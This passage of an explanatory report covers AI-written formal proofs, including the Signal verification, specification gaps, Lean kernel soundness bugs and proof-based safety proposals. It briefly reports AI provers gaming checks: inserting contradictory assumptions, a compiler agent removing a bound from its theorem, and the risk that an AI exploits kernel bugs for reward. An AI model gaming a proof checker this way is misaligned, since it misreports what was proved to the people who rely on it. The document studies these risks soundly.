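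The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. (The summary of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives only "over three million lines".) The proof relies on about 26,000 trusted lines, which contain the specifications and the description of the processor. Lean checks the proof, but a mistake in the trusted lines could make the theorems mean something other than people think. The trusted lines are about 1/250 the length of the proof, but they are still a lot to review, at about three times the length of seL4's C code.

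According to *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), the work took four weeks, and people had to review only about 1% of the code base. By comparison, seL4's proof took about 20 person-years, but the four weeks are elapsed time for many agents and exclude the years of research behind the tools. The verified code is 560 KB, according to *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026). An AArch64 instruction takes four bytes, so this is at most about 140,000 instructions, with at least 45 lines of proof per instruction.

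The agents found no new flaws in the parts of Signal they verified. To test whether the method would detect a flaw, the team made a separate copy of the code and put back two bugs that Signal had already fixed. In both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications are strong enough to rule out some real mistakes, though two bugs are a small sample.

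The theorems cover only part of the library. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the team verified a small test program built around libsignal's code for one-to-one sessions and messages. The team left the library code unmodified, whereas researchers have often written a new implementation to make verification easier. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) reports that the verification excluded group chats, the Android and iOS apps, key generation, and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes.

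### Compilers and the Linux kernel

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made a forecast about AI verification of two larger targets, compilers and the Linux kernel. So far, AI has made more progress towards verifying compilers than towards verifying the kernel.

A compiler reads one file and writes another, usually without responding to outside events while it runs. Its specification is also relatively clear: the output program must behave as the source program does. The agent in Paraskevopoulou's experiment proved this for one stage of CertiCoq, but only for programs that terminate, and it had an expert proof to copy from. Claude's Python interpreter required a similar proof, since it too had to follow the rules of a programming language. Both are much smaller than the compilers that build most software, which have millions of lines of code and hundreds of interacting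 optimisations.

The zlib proof is a start on verifying the Linux kernel, but it covers a self-contained compression routine in a system with tens of millions of lines of source code. Much of the rest runs on several processor cores at once, shares data between them and responds to hardware unpredictably timed events. Anthropic and Theorem left concurrency out of their model. Kernel code also depends on the kind of shared invariants that agents failed to handle in Vero, and there is no complete formal specification of what Linux should do.

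## What a checked proof leaves unproved

### Specifications that permit the wrong program

Even a complete formal specification of Linux might not be the right one. A proof checker confirms only that a program meets the given specification. For example, a specification for a program that finds the largest element of an array might require only that the result be at least as large as every element. A program that adds up the absolute values of the elements would meet that specification, but for an array holding 3, 5 and −4, it would return 12 instead of 5.

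The proof of this wrong program is valid, at least if integers can be arbitrarily large. The loop invariant is that the running total is at least zero and at least as large as each of the first `i` elements. Adding the absolute value of the next element cannot make the total smaller, and it makes the total at least as large as that element. The program would fail the missing condition, that some element equals the result, because its result of 12 is not in the array.

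*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in real software. It started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues reported in Python projects, and produced a formal specification, a correct program and a proof for each. In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off parts of histograms because it computed the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The specification requires a box that contains every point and has a point on each of its four sides. Without the second condition, a box that was far too large would pass. These are the same two conditions as for the array, applied in four directions.

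Without a formal specification, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote patches that passed hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues. About a quarter of those patches were still wrong on some input. When the model had a correct formal specification to verify its work against, it passed the tests for 95.1% of the issues, which cut the failures by two thirds. Some of that gain may come from extra information in the specifications, since the system that wrote them could see the correct patch and the tests, although Ma and colleagues rejected any specification that revealed the fix.

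When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. The usual fault was that the specification constrained only part of the required behaviour, as in the weakened array example. The paper reports that 56% of these specifications passed an audit by other language models, but also that 92% of those from unresolved issues and 51% of those from resolved issues failed. If more than half failed in both groups, at most 49% can have passed overall. Either the figures describe different sets of specifications or one of them is wrong, but on any reading a large share of the specifications were faulty.

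Not long ago, models were much worse at writing proofs than specifications. On the *VERINA* benchmark (Ye et al., 2026), with one attempt per task, OpenAI's o3 wrote sound and complete specifications 52.3% of the time but succeeded at only 4.9% of the proofs. Goedel-Code-Prover has since done far better on the benchmark's proofs, though under different conditions.

Specifications are also hard to grade. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had six models write Rocq specifications for 164 short programming exercises. A specification passed if a model could prove that it accepted all the correct input-output pairs (about 756 per exercise) and could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% of the exercises. But when experts wrote the specifications, the best model could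 prove that they accepted all the correct pairs for only 30% of the exercises. The low score therefore reflects the difficulty of the proofs more than the quality of the specifications.

### Proofs that only look complete

A file can look verified without proving anything useful. In *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026), an agent starts from a Python program and must write the Lean code, tests and theorems itself. The benchmark's announcement, *veribench launch*, describes a file that compiles, passes a few tests and states that the function `myAdd` returns `a + b`, but whose proof is only the placeholder `sorry`. Even when the proofs are complete, the theorems may cover too little of what the program should do.

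A prover can also cheat with a complete proof. Rute (2025) warned in a Lean discussion forum that an AI system could put contradictory assumptions before a theorem, such as 0 = 1, from which any conclusion follows. Rute said such tricks were rare so far. The compiler agent that removed a bound from its theorem did something similar. In both cases, the kernel correctly accepts a proof of the wrong statement. Fixing the statement in advance, as Google DeepMind did for Signal, prevents both.

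### Testing a specification

Researchers test specifications by looking for wrong programs that satisfy them. Ma and colleagues first check that the original, buggy code fails verification. They then change one operator at a time in the correct program and require most of the altered versions to fail. A few may pass legitimately because the change doesn't affect the result, such as changing `>` to `≥` in the array program.

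These mutation tests can miss a serious gap. Changing `>` to `<` makes the array program return the smallest element, which violates even the weakened specification. Every other one-operator change either leaves the program correct or makes it fail verification, so the weakened specification would pass the test. A program that returns the sum of absolute values exposes the gap, but no one-operator change produces it, so somebody has to think of it. Ma and colleagues had language models try to write incorrect programs that pass verification. The benchmark keeps these programs so that others can repeat the check.

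A specification can also be impossible to meet. For example, no program could return a result that is greater than every element and equal to one of them, because the result would have to be greater than itself. For the Vero benchmark, Ye and colleagues used machine-checked proofs that specifications were impossible to meet to find and correct bad ones. Such proofs cannot show that a specification is right or complete, so people also reviewed every specification.

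Even with a good specification, SWE-Proof's guarantee has gaps. The verifier checks a version of the patch written in its own language, not the Python code that the project runs. The proof also relies on axioms about the existing functions that the patch calls. Ma and colleagues tested these axioms and compared the verified version with the Python code on at least 100,000 inputs, but they could not prove that the axioms hold or that the two versions always agree.

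### Bugs outside the verified code

Programs written in a proof assistant avoid the translation problem, but they still depend on other software. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura describes an experiment by Kim Morrison of Lean FRO, where Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean as lean-zip. The main theorem about lean-zip is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level.

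Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy that theorem without compressing anything. The theorem also doesn't require the compressed data to follow the zlib format or restrict how the decompressor handles files from other programs. Zlib's existing tests, which lean-zip passed, provide evidence on some of these points. Claude's later proof about the Linux kernel's zlib code deals with the format directly.

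*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt, also using Claude, to break lean-zip. The agent received the code without its theorems or documentation, so that it would not learn the code was verified and give up. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In nearly 106 million executions, they found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two faults elsewhere.

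The first bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, and no theorem covered that part. A 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes. The program then tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs use for tasks such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime allocated 24 + n. But 64-bit arithmetic starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴, so when n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime allocated only 23 bytes. Reading a file into that space could overwrite whatever came after it in memory. It affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then.

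More theorems about lean-zip could have prevented the first fault but not the second, because every proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime works. Random testing of CompCert, a verified C compiler, showed the same pattern in 2011. It found bugs in the compiler's unverified front end and none in its verified optimisation passes.

A fault outside the kernel can make a false theorem look proved. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) used a bug in Lean's string-slicing function to get checkmarks beside a tiny bogus proof of the theorem, which took Anthropic 13 million lines to prove formally.

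### Bugs in the kernel

A kernel bug is even more serious, because it can let through a proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it.

The cause was a missing check, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The kernel is supposed to check that every expression in a definition is well formed. But for one complicated kind of data type, it first simplified the definition, which removed some expressions before it had checked them. The false proof contained an invalid expression that was removed this way. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

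The proof also passed nanoda, a separate Lean checker written in Rust. Nanoda examined the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug that let through an expression used in the proof. Nanoda's developers had fixed the bug about a week earlier, so the current version would have rejected the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

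Triggering the kernel bug requires a program that bypasses Lean's usual checks and sends a definition directly to the kernel, so nobody would do it by accident. But an AI system might do it deliberately, because training rewards it for proofs that the kernel accepts, and exploiting a bug could be easier than finding a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs without being asked.

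Researchers disagree about how much a second checker helps. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that Lean's kernel does too much and that storing proofs for others to recheck is a burden with little benefit. Paulson, who created Isabelle, knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence that independent checkers help, although it comes from a deliberate search for bugs and not from a false proof that somebody was relying on.

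In October, Lean's developers made rechecking proofs much easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox, optionally with four additional kernels. One of these, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner.

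The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes like the one in July, but not bugs in the compiler or runtime that con-leche relies on. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler or runtime bug would now have to affect both Lean and Rust to go unnoticed.

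The consistency proof still depends on the official Lean kernel, which checked it. Con-leche can check Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library in about 100 seconds, but de Moura warns that the current method of exporting proofs to other kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects, some of which exceed 50 million lines.

### What to ask when a proof is "checked in Lean"

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives four questions to ask about a Lean proof, particularly one written by AI:

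1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem. This version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this error quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions, where errors are harder to find. Reviewers of the trusted lines of the Signal proof face the same difficulty.

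Answering the second question can take a lot of computing power. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages, which a language model writes. Six kernels accepted every file after the site repaired two that no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean. But in thirteen places, the pages claimed more than the files proved. The site is minor and the sample is small, but most of the problems concerned the first question, which no kernel can settle.

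### From verified software to safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want to require proofs beyond software. For example, they want DNA synthesis machines to refuse to operate without a proof of safety. Andrew Dickson objects that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols. A proof about the physical world is only as good as the model it uses, and nobody can prove that the model is accurate.

Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain design errors in its landing computer. Their proof did not rule out a defective transistor or guarantee a safe landing. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software and programming errors account for only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions.

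The problem is much harder in biology. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A proof about a synthesis machine would also not show that the machine in the laboratory matched the one in the proof.

Omohundro agrees with most of these points but not with the conclusion. Engineers already build reliable bridges using approximate models, because they know when those models work. Software could prove that a new bridge follows their design rules, and anyone could check the proof. But the rules are meant for designers who want the bridge to stand, and a designer who wanted it to collapse could look for a flaw that the rules don't prohibit. Omohundro accepts that current engineering practice probably would not withstand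 a powerful adversary and wants more detailed models and proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries.

This makes the accuracy of the models more important, and attackers can exploit whatever a model leaves out. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells so often that nearby bits change, even though the program never writes to them. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents does not cover this attack. Omohundro uses Rowhammer to argue for modelling the electronics as well, but it also supports Dickson's objection, since a more detailed model may still leave something out.

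Omohundro defends a design for a DNA synthesis machine that would make only sequences with a digital signature from an approved body. Sensors would delete the machine's cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. This is a more modest aim than proving that a sequence is harmless. Formal verification is well suited to proving that the machine's software rejects unsigned sequences, but people would still have to decide which sequences were safe to sign, and engineers would have to test whether the sensors worked.
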